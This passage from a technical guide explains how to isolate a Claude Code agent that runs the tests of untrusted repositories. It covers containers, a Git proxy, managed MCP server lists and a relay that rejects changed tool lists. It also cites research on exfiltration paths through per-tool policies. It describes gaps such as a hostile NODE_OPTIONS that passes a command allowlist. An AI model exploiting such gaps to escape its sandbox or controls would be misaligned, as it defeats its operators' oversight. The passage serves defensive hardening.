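The team has to install the project's packages when it builds the image, before the agent starts. A separate job can push the patch to a new branch after the agent exits. If the agent has to push the patch itself, the team could use a Git proxy like the one in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which checks that the push goes to the permitted branch before adding the real token.

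The absolute paths stop the harness from running a fake `git` by accident, but they don't limit what the project's tests can do. The agent's job is to run those tests, which can contain any code a stranger has written. That code runs with the agent's access, so withholding credentials and restricting network access matter more than the paths.

For the same reason, the launch relies on a container rather than Claude Code's built-in sandbox. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic says in its guide to sandbox environments that this sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs. The team could still turn it on inside the container as an extra layer.

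The issue server runs outside the container, so it inherits nothing from the harness. A team that needs a local server should define the complete entry in `managed-mcp.json`, the file that fixes the list of servers. Claude Code can also filter servers with an allowlist of exact commands, but Anthropic warns that the check ignores the `env` block. An allowlist entry for `node server.js` would therefore also approve that command with a hostile `NODE_OPTIONS`. OpenClaw had the same gap with `git fetch`.

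The relay is the one component a team would probably have to build, because none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli audited compares a tool list with an earlier one. For a single tool, the relay can be a short program that rejects any list that differs from the approved copy. It should fetch the list itself at the start of each run and check every later list before it reaches the harness. The team also has to pin the server's version, because the relay checks the tool's definition, not its behaviour.

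Reviewing changes takes little time for one tool but becomes substantial work for many. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) models policies that specify what each tool may read and where its output may go. If each policy has an 8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a set of 10 tools has a 22% chance of containing at least one open path for stolen data. With 200 tools the chance is 99%, even though the policies block 92% of individual attacks. Real errors tend to cluster, because a policy writer who misunderstands one tool often misunderstands similar ones. When Karunanithi had 15 language models write policies for 114 real tools, the policies blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets left a path open.

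The first few runs will probably fail because something is missing. If the tests need a database, the team can start an empty one inside the container and set `DATABASE_URL` to its address, which keeps the production password out of reach. Using the developer's own `DATABASE_URL` would be quicker but would expose the real password to every test in the repository. To catch shortcuts like this later, the team can keep an automatic check that sets all twelve sample variables to recognisable dummy values, runs the launch script with `/usr/bin/env` in place of the agent, and fails if any dummy value appears in the output.
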